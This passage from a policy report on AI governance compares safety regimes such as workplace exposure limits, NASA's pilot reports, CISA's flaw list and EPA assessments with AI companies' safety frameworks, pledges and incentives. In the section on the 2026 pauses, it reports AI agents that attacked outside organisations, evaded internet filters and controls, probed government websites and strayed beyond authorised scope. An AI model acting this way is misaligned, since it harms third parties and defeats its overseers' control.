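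ACGIH often had more influence on the law than the government's own researchers at NIOSH did. OSHA adopted almost all of ACGIH's 1968 list in 1971, and used a newer ACGIH list when it updated its rules in 1989. It left 42 substances out of the update because ACGIH had no limit for them, even though NIOSH had recommended one. For 59 substances with a NIOSH recommendation, the new legal limit was typically 2.5 times as high as NIOSH recommended. A court struck down the update in 1992, and many of the limits OSHA enforces still date from the 1968 list.

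The private limits therefore needed a sound basis. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) traced the evidence ACGIH gave for them. Unpublished communications from companies were important in setting limits for 104 substances, and for 15 of those they were the only evidence cited. Castleman and Ziem were mostly unable to get copies.

A letter from a company isn't necessarily wrong, and companies often had the only measurements of what their workers breathed, but a company can choose which measurements to send. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 Du Pont memo that calls it particularly important to report data when the company thinks a limit is "too low", meaning too strict. If a company has ten studies and sends only the five that found no harm, the committee will see no sign of disagreement,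 even if every number it receives is accurate.

Outsiders could at least check the published research. In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) collected 158 pairs of figures on exposure and harm from the studies that ACGIH cited in 1976. They found that ACGIH's limits corresponded better to the exposure levels in those studies than to how many workers had fallen ill, and concluded that the limits partly reflected what industry could already achieve. Egilman and Reinert argue in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that the asbestos limit was known to be inadequate when ACGIH first proposed it.

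The number of illnesses the limits prevented is hard to estimate because cancer from asbestos can appear decades after a worker inhales the fibres, and by then the worker may have had several employers. A committee that chose the wrong limit could not have learned this from hospital counts within a few years, as a committee could have from the walker figures.

### NASA's confidential reports from pilots

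In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for sharing the warning with other airlines such as TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of such errors in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which cannot punish them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA removes their names before sharing anything.

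FAA rules forbid the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it still will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional and the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a good reason to report mistakes quickly, even those nobody else noticed.

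NASA's analysts read new reports within a few working days. If one describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They also publish lessons in a monthly newsletter and put the anonymous reports in a database that anyone can search. NASA can't require a change, so airlines, manufacturers and the FAA decide what to do with the information.

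NASA has received more than two million reports, and flying has become far safer since 1976. However, nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the reports, because airlines also introduced better training, more reliable engines and devices that warn pilots of high ground. The reports are good for discovering hazards, but they can't show how often an error occurs, since people choose whether to send one. A rise from 100 reports to 200 could mean that a problem is getting worse or that pilots have started to take it seriously.

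### The list of exploited software flaws

Organisations can't repair every flaw in their software at once, so it helps to know which ones attackers are using. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, began publishing a list of these flaws under *BOD 22-01*, its directive to federal agencies. A flaw must have a standard identifying number, evidence that someone has exploited it, and an available fix to be listed. Federal agencies must repair each listed flaw by a deadline, typically within three weeks, while other organisations can use the list as advice.

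The security company Bitsight compared how quickly 1.4 million organisations fixed flaws on and off the list. Flaws on the list took a median of 174 days to fix, according to The Record, while others took 621 days, according to The Register. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. About 40% of organisations with no duty to meet the deadlines also met them, SC Media reports.

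These figures don't establish that the list made private companies act faster. CISA chooses flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and companies would probably hurry to fix many of those without it. The gap also depends on how severe the flaw is. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that companies fixed critical flaws on the list 2.6 times faster than other critical flaws, but that there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. A stronger study would check whether companies fix a flaw faster once CISA lists it, and compare this with how they fix similar flaws that attackers are exploiting but CISA hasn't yet listed.

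The difference between federal agencies and everyone else is more informative, because both had the same list and only the agencies had to follow it. This difference is consistent with a legal duty having an effect beyond that of the information alone, though agencies may differ from private companies in other ways. Both are still slow to fix flaws. VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports data from Qualys, another security company, in which the share of critical flaws in the catalogue still open after seven days rose from 56% to 63% over four years. Over the same period, organisations dealt with 6.5 times as many flaws.

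### Chemical assessments at the Environmental Protection Agency

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has assessed the toxicity of chemicals through its Integrated Risk Information System. An assessment estimates, for example, how much of a chemical people can take in every day without appreciable harm. Regulators in the United States and abroad use the assessments to set limits, which the assessments don't do themselves, and a company cleaning up contaminated land may use them to decide how clean the land needs to be.

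The evidence was valuable but arrived very slowly. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA had 70 assessments in progress and had completed four in the previous two fiscal years. At that rate, finishing the 70 would have taken 35 years. Reviews by the White House budget office and other agencies usually added six months or more to each assessment, according to GAO's *Chemical Assessments*. If new research appeared during a delay, EPA might have to repeat much of the work, delaying the assessment further.

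EPA had no legal deadline for this programme. GAO's *EPA Chemical Assessments* (2009) suggests that the lack of legal consequences may have contributed to the delays, but a deadline might not have been enough. EPA's separate programme for new chemicals had one and met it only 10% of the time, according to Borst's *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (2025). EPA blamed a shortage of staff and money, while GAO blamed the lack of a standard review process.

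Ten years after GAO's first warnings, the problem was still there. EPA's leaders stopped the assessment process from June to December 2018 while they discussed priorities, according to a 2019 GAO report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Unjustifiably Delays Release of Toxic Chemical Assessments* reports that 13 of the 15 assessments under way were still at the first of seven steps by August 2020. In July 2025, EPA announced that it would close the research office that ran the assessment programme.

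GAO measured delays and finished assessments, so its findings can't show how many people became ill because a limit came late. The case is still a warning for AI evaluation, because a competent agency can fail to deliver even a well-respected product if other officials can repeatedly reopen the work.

### The conditions behind the successes

The table compares the cases on five conditions that seem to have helped.

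| Condition | Baby walkers | Workplace limits | Pilots' reports | Software flaws | EPA assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, countable harm | Yes | No, illness often comes years later | Near-misses are frequent but hard to count | Yes | No, illness often comes years later |
| Stable product | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No, but CISA keeps adding to the list | Yes |
| Trusted data | Yes, from hospitals | Disputed, some from companies | Yes, NASA removes names | Yes, from known attacks | Respected, but often contested |
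| Someone who turns data into a rule | ASTM | ACGIH | FAA and airlines | CISA | EPA and other regulators |
| Legal backstop | A rule in preparation, then in force | OSHA limits, many very old | FAA regulation | For federal agencies only | No deadline |

Five cases can't prove which condition matters most. The walker case met all five conditions and had the best-documented success, but the pilots' reports and the software list have been useful without meeting them all. Chemicals were stable products with an active standards body, but results were poor where the evidence was secret or late. AI meets some of the conditions for everyday misuse and agent accidents, but hardly any for the most serious harms.

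An agency could count AI agents that break into other organisations' systems, much as CPSC counted falls, and the reporting schemes that began in 2026 are a step towards that. For a catastrophe that hasn't happened, the count is zero, and a developer can learn very little from it. If an event occurred once a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. Ruling out a rate of one per century with 95% confidence would take 300 years without an event.

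Even good injury data can miss rare hazards. CPSC (2026) says its system has relied on about 70 of the country's more than 5,000 emergency departments. If a product injured 100 people a year, and each was equally likely to go to any of those departments, there would be roughly a one in four chance that none went to a hospital in the sample.

Reports of near-misses are a partial answer in AI, as in aviation. The crew that narrowly missed the mountain had made the same mistake that killed people on the TWA flight. But a failed attempt to get help from a chatbot is much less certain to resemble the early stages of a successful biological attack.

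Developers can also use a test that simulates the harm, as ASTM did for baby walkers with a dummy on a table. ASTM's designers knew the children's weight and the walkers' speed because thousands of children had already fallen. Hospital figures could then show whether walkers that passed the test hurt fewer children. A trial with novices and harmless microbes may be the best available test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but nobody can check it in the same way, because that would require data from real attacks.

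ASTM could spend two and a half years on its standard because walkers changed little between 1994 and 1997. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a standard that sets a pass mark on one benchmark may be obsolete before anyone adopts it.

An AI standard could get around this the way CISA's list does. The flaws on the list change constantly, but the instruction to repair each one by its deadline stays the same. The AI standard could require developers to run the tests on a public agency's current list before each release, and the agency would update the list as models improve. Some AI hazards also change less than the models do. For example, an agent with unrestricted internet access is a risk whichever model runs it.

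The data on walkers could be trusted because it came from hospitals, which had no reason to make walkers look safe. In AI, most of the data comes from developers, as much of ACGIH's came from chemical companies, and the agencies rarely publish enough for outsiders to check it. An agency could reduce this problem by basing a threshold on a company's evidence only if independent scientists can see all of it, including unfavorable test results.

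NASA's system would be a good model for incident reports. A neutral body could receive them, remove the names of the company and its staff, and send the lessons to every developer. The protection for developers who report would have to be narrower than it is for pilots, because a developer may make millions from a product it released carelessly. It could cover prompt reports of accidental near-misses but exclude recklessness and serious damage. With so few developers, a detailed description of an incident could easily identify the company even after the names are removed.

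Agencies can also lose trust when they collect data. CPSC is replacing its injury system with one that should collect hospital records faster and from every state. In September 2026, lawmakers objected that hospitals would have to give patients' names, birth dates and addresses to a contractor, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). CPSC says it won't receive identifying details, and Farmington Voice's *Federal Agency Clarifies Hospital Data Sharing for Injury Surveillance* reports that hospitals can still decline to take part. An AI agency that asked for users' conversations would probably face the same objections.

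ASTM's committee turned the accident data on baby walkers into a single test that an independent laboratory could run, so CPSC did not have to persuade each manufacturer separately. Government staff helped design the test and tried out the new walkers. The White House Accord gives no public body a comparable role. NIST could do for AI what CPSC's staff did for walkers, since it has long experience of bringing companies and scientists together on technical standards. The hard part would be deciding how much uplift is too much, because that cannot be settled by measurement.

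Walker manufacturers wrote their standard while a mandatory rule was pending, and the law required CPSC to defer to the standard once it worked and nearly all of them followed it. A similar law for AI could let an agency act only where a voluntary standard is inadequate or too few developers comply. Developers now risk less by writing a weak standard in the United States, because Executive Order 14409 doesn't authorise licensing. The European Commission can restrict models, which gives companies that sell in Europe a stronger reason to write a good standard.

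A backstop also needs an agency with enough staff to judge whether a standard works. Consumer Reports says CPSC's full-time staff has fallen from 546 in 2024 to about 459 and that some of its rules have stalled (Scripps News, *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog*). The commission disputes the criticism and points to a record number of recalls.

"Nearly everyone" would have to mean something stricter for AI. If 1% of baby walkers fail the stair test, most children are still protected, because a bad walker endangers only the child in it. If five of six developers follow a standard on biological weapons and the sixth publishes the weights of an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker can use the sixth model, so the other five developers' compliance may prevent very little.

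## Do developers change their commitments when the evidence changes?

New evidence can change what developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after their own AI agents attacked outsiders, but the reports of these pauses don't cite a government finding as the reason. Anthropic had already withdrawn its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. It did so partly because its tests no longer gave clear answers, and partly because it feared that rivals would continue development if it stopped.

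### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models, and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 cases, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

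The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Far fewer documented how they protect their model weights from theft. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with eleven companies at zero and none at full marks, the average can't be that high.)

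Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic credit for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only non-public information counted, so companies got no credit for testifying to Congress or selling software to an agency. All sixteen companies belonged to a consortium run by the institute, but the researchers found no evidence that they shared non-public information through it. Google and Microsoft would presumably get credit today, since both now have testing agreements with the US centre.

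A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had promised to publish only some of this information and an agreement with a government may require confidentiality. A high score may not show that the promise changed what a company did. Some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they don't make models that produce them. Others may have got credit for work they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months what they have done about each commitment, which would help to show whether the promise made a difference.

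### What the safety frameworks leave open

The frameworks that companies wrote after the Seoul summit are longer and more technical than the 2023 pledges. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that combined the best existing passage on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's best passages.

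This was a demanding test, since the other industries have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers also scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The researchers may also have had a conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

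Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for sharing information with governments and other companies. Anthropic had promised to tell a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic protections. OpenAI scored only 10%, because its framework mentions working with governments but doesn't specify what it would tell them. Yet Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI and one other company with sharing information. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI shares information under a separate agreement, which it could probably end without breaking its framework.

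The frameworks also give companies little guidance on how to use government evidence. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring how risk changes outside the company, for instance because attackers become more skilled. Most companies promise to measure the uplift from their models but not to track the number of attempts (*N* in the earlier formula) or how often attackers succeed with existing tools (*p*₀). Even if an intelligence agency gave such a company an excellent estimate of *N*, the company's framework would not specify how to respond.

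None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A company can therefore commission an independent test and withhold results it dislikes without violating its framework.

### How companies revise their frameworks

A company should change its framework when it learns something new, but it may also be tempted to move a threshold that its model is about to cross. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if the company explains the change, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies often don't.

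The clearest example is xAI. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the specific capability thresholds for hacking in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. As a result, xAI no longer had to explain a result above its own limit, though this doesn't prove that it removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. The final version also weakened several promises. For example, xAI had committed in February to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but in August it said only that it "may" do so.

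Google DeepMind also made its thresholds less precise. An earlier version of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. The next version referred only to substantial acceleration compared with historical rates. A government that measured a doubling could have told Google DeepMind that its model matched the old example, but would find it much harder to say whether the same result meets the new description.

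Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its commitments and usually gives reasons. In October 2024, for example, it allowed up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments instead of three, because its teams were spending too much time repeating tests and too little improving them. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers more dangerous models, to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it.

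That argument about who the attackers are is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. A post from around that time, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, shows the suspicion such changes arouse. Evidence from an intelligence agency on how attackers obtain models could have helped show whether the suspicion was fair.

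### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

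Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post published the same day. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the results arrived. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but found that because it was uncertain itself, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

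The company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that protecting a model from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

The new policy adds the argument that if one careful developer stopped while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that it "wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

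Governments could have weakened two of these reasons. Better evidence on what stops real attackers might have resolved some of the ambiguous biology results, and security agencies could have helped a company protect its weights. Neither would have removed the worry about competitors.

Anthropic still makes some promises that don't depend on anyone else. It will maintain or strengthen its current protections against people with basic technical training who want help with chemical or biological weapons. It will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which must disclose when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds fairly little to the risk from rivals' models. For greater dangers, the policy recommends measures for the whole industry but doesn't commit Anthropic to taking all of them alone.

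Critics saw the change as a betrayal of the company's main promise. Futurism compared it with OpenAI's drift away from its founding principles, and PC Gamer titled its article *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that gives personal views rather than the company's, defends the change. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

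Readers disagreed about what Anthropic's supporters had led people to expect. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of if-then commitments, which said "we will delay" if safeguards weren't ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read this as implying "unless others aren't delaying". Anthropic had left itself a way out, as its defenders say. But a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive, and governments and rivals can't rely much on a pledge that the company can drop at that point.

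Anthropic explained its changes more fully than most developers. Stelling and colleagues contrast its detailed public reasoning with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, though their scores predate Anthropic's new policy.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Under its new policy, Anthropic would still delay a model in some circumstances. If it has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead over competitors, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, it will match their level of safety and delay until it does. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, it will try to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

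For now, a model is highly capable in this sense if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The two promises to delay therefore don't cover a model that is exceptionally dangerous only in biology, although the promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard could. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect since April, keeps the section on competitors.

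Other companies have similar clauses. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework lets the company judge its safeguards against competitors' practices, and Google DeepMind's lets it justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Anthropic's previous policy also said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had an equally dangerous model without them.

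The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Some researchers worry that relative thresholds could lower every developer's standards. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time with existing tools and 3% of the time with either of two new models. The first model released raises the success rate by two percentage points, and the second adds nothing because attackers can already use the first. If each developer expects the other to release its model, both can truthfully argue that their own makes no difference, but the attack's success rate still rises to 3%.

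Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether its competitors meet these conditions. A government might be able to supply that information. An agency that tests several companies' models and safeguards could tell each company, in confidence, whether the others meet an agreed standard. Most discussion of government evidence concerns the danger itself, but a developer that fears being undercut may care more about what its rivals are doing.

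### The pauses of 2026

Despite this worry about rivals, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026.

| What the company stopped | Reported evidence or background |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: two weeks of training aimed at releasing its latest models, announced on 18 August; its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July |
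| OpenAI: internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, from early August | Its own judgement that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks, described on 31 August | Its disclosure a month earlier that its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI: most other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, in late September | Agents that got around internet controls or probed US government websites |
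| OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, both from 2026, cover the August training pauses. Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. News agencies differ on what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past an internet filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government sites in the summer. Reuters relayed The Wall Street Journal's report about GPT-6.1 Astra.

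Each case thus involved an incident or the company's own assessment, though government evidence may also have contributed. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI found that the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task. OpenAI later shelved the next version for much the same fault. UK AISI's finding may have led OpenAI to look harder for the fault, but the reports mention only internal tests.

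Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June over a government concern, but it was obeying an order it disagreed with, so this is poor evidence that a company will act voluntarily on what a government tells it.

These pauses mostly concerned agents that escaped a company's control and broke into other people's systems, and none concerned biological weapons. Such a break-in quickly causes trouble for the company itself, because the victims, the company's customers and the authorities all know whom to blame.

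### When shared evidence can change the outcome

A simple game shows why it matters who bears the losses from lax safety. Two developers each choose to be strict or lax. A lax developer saves money and wins customers from a strict one, but it also expects to lose *c* from accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. The table shows one developer's payoffs in arbitrary units, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

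| This developer's choice | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 0 |
| Lax | 4 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

If *c* is below 1, a developer does better by being lax, whatever its rival does. With *c* at 0.5, a lax developer gets 3.5 instead of 3 against a strict rival, and 1.5 instead of 0 against a lax one. Both developers therefore choose to be lax and get 1.5 each, although they would each get 3 if both were strict. Evidence that raises *c* from 0.2 to 0.7 doesn't change either developer's choice, because *c* is still below 1.

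If *c* is between 1 and 2, being strict pays only if the rival is strict too. At 1.5, a developer with a strict rival gets 3 for being strict and 2.5 for being lax. With a lax rival, it gets nothing for being strict and 0.5 for being lax. The developer therefore has to guess what its rival will do. If *q* is the chance that the rival is strict, being strict is the better choice when

3*q* > *q*(4 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)(2 − *c*), which simplifies to *q* > 2 − *c*

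A developer needs to be more than 80% confident that its rival will be strict if *c* is 1.2, but only more than 20% confident if *c* is 1.8. If *c* is 2 or more, the developer loses nothing by being strict, whatever its rival does.

Evidence can be particularly useful in the middle range when each developer knows the other has it. Suppose both have privately learned that *c* is 1.5, but each thinks the other still believes it is 0.5. Each will expect the other to be lax, and so will be lax itself. If an agency publishes the finding, or briefs both in the same room, each knows that the other knows. Each can then expect the other to be strict, although they might still fail to coordinate. Separate confidential briefings wouldn't have this effect, which is another drawback of the US centre's decision to stop publishing.

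Coordination is harder with more developers. If being strict is worthwhile only when five rivals are all strict, and each independently has a 90% chance of being strict, there is only a 59% chance that all five are. A developer would then need a *c* above 1.41, compared with 1.1 with a single rival. This resembles Anthropic's argument that the least careful companies set the pace. Its promise to match competitors that can show they are safe is the sort of strategy that makes sense in the middle range.

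The game leaves out most of the people who could be hurt. If a model helps someone cause an epidemic, nearly all the harm falls on strangers, and only the part that comes back to the developer counts towards *c*. Say the developer would bear 1% of the harm. If a government study raises the estimate of expected public harm from 10 units to 50, *c* rises only from 0.1 to 0.5, and being lax is still in the developer's interest. A developer that cared only about its own interests would then do nothing, even if the evidence were excellent and the danger much greater than anyone had thought. Real developers also care about other people, and their staff may refuse to work on something they consider reckless, but a policy that relies on such scruples would work worst on the company that has the fewest.

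### What could make a lax developer pay

Liability could make the developer bear more of the harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that American courts can already take voluntary standards into account, because judges ask whether a company acted reasonably, not only whether it followed common practice. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found that the lack of one breached the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

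A court that reasoned this way about AI would need some estimate of the risk, and an official finding could supply it. Suppose a safeguard would cost $2 million and prevent an accident causing $500 million of damage. If the developer could reasonably put the chance of the accident at 0.1%, the expected damage would be $500,000, and leaving out the safeguard would look defensible. If a government report had put the chance at 1%, the expected damage would be $5 million, and a developer that knew of the report would find it much harder to justify leaving the safeguard out.

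If an agency has announced that a danger isn't immediate or widespread, a developer may also quote the announcement in its defence in court, even if officials meant something much narrower. An agency that expects courts to read its findings has another reason to say how confident it is and what it didn't test.

Liability is weakest where the possible harm is greatest. Victims of an epidemic might never be able to prove that a chatbot had helped to cause it, and no company can pay out more than it owns. Compensation is also limited in the American nuclear industry, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't limit the harm an accident could do.

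Insurance can make a developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong. If an official finding raises the estimated yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 0.1% to 0.5%, a fair premium rises from $1 million to $5 million. Insurers could also offer a discount for safeguards that a government had tested. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the nuclear industry that found insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly consider how well an operator manages risk, as well as whether it meets the legal minimum. But an insurer prices only the claims it might have to pay, so the premium doesn't reflect any harm above the policy's limit.

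Customers could have a similar effect if the danger affects them directly. A bank may refuse to use an agent that a government has caught attacking outside systems, because the next victim could be one of the bank's partners. The bank has much less reason to reject a model that does its job well but might help a stranger make a weapon.

The prospect of regulation could raise *c* for every developer at once. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and that New York has passed a similar law. A voluntary promise can thus become enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

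Such a fine is small for a company that spends billions on computing, and it could penalize the more useful commitments. A company that promises to add a safeguard when a model succeeds in 10% of tests can clearly break its promise, while one that promises to act "as appropriate" almost can't. Legislators could avoid this by setting a minimum level of precision or requiring companies to use thresholds that a public body helped write. The European Union's fines of up to 3% of turnover are a stronger threat, but only if companies believe the Commission will impose them.

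### Could official findings discourage testing?

Developers may prefer not to request a test if its findings could make them easier to sue. Kierans and colleagues describe a precedent in Japan, where researchers found that nuclear power rules before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Operators could follow every formal procedure and still leave serious safety problems unaddressed.

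Suppose an AI developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a serious fault, which a government test would find. If it skips the test and the fault exists, it expects to pay $10 million in claims, because it can say it didn't know. If the test puts the fault on record, it would have to pay $60 million in claims or spend $40 million on a repair. It would choose the repair, so the fault would cost it $30 million more than if it had skipped the test. Asking for the test therefore costs the developer $9 million on average, even if the test itself is free.

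The answer is different if courts treat a developer that refused a suitable test as though it had known about the fault. The developer would then face $60 million in claims whether it knew about the fault or refused the test, and testing and repairing the model would save it $6 million on average. A legislature could get a similar result by requiring the test, or by temporarily protecting a developer from the higher claims while it repairs a fault that a government tester has found.

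Keeping every result secret would also make developers more willing to take part, but it would remove much of the pressure that official findings can create, because customers, insurers and courts can't respond to results they never see. It might be better to give the developer a set period to fix the problem and then publish the finding and the repair together, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

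It is hard to say how much this fear affects developers today. Five large developers had testing agreements with the US centre by May 2026, so it hasn't stopped them from agreeing to tests. But agencies have published few damaging findings about American models, and a company may be less willing to be tested once such a finding has cost it money in court.
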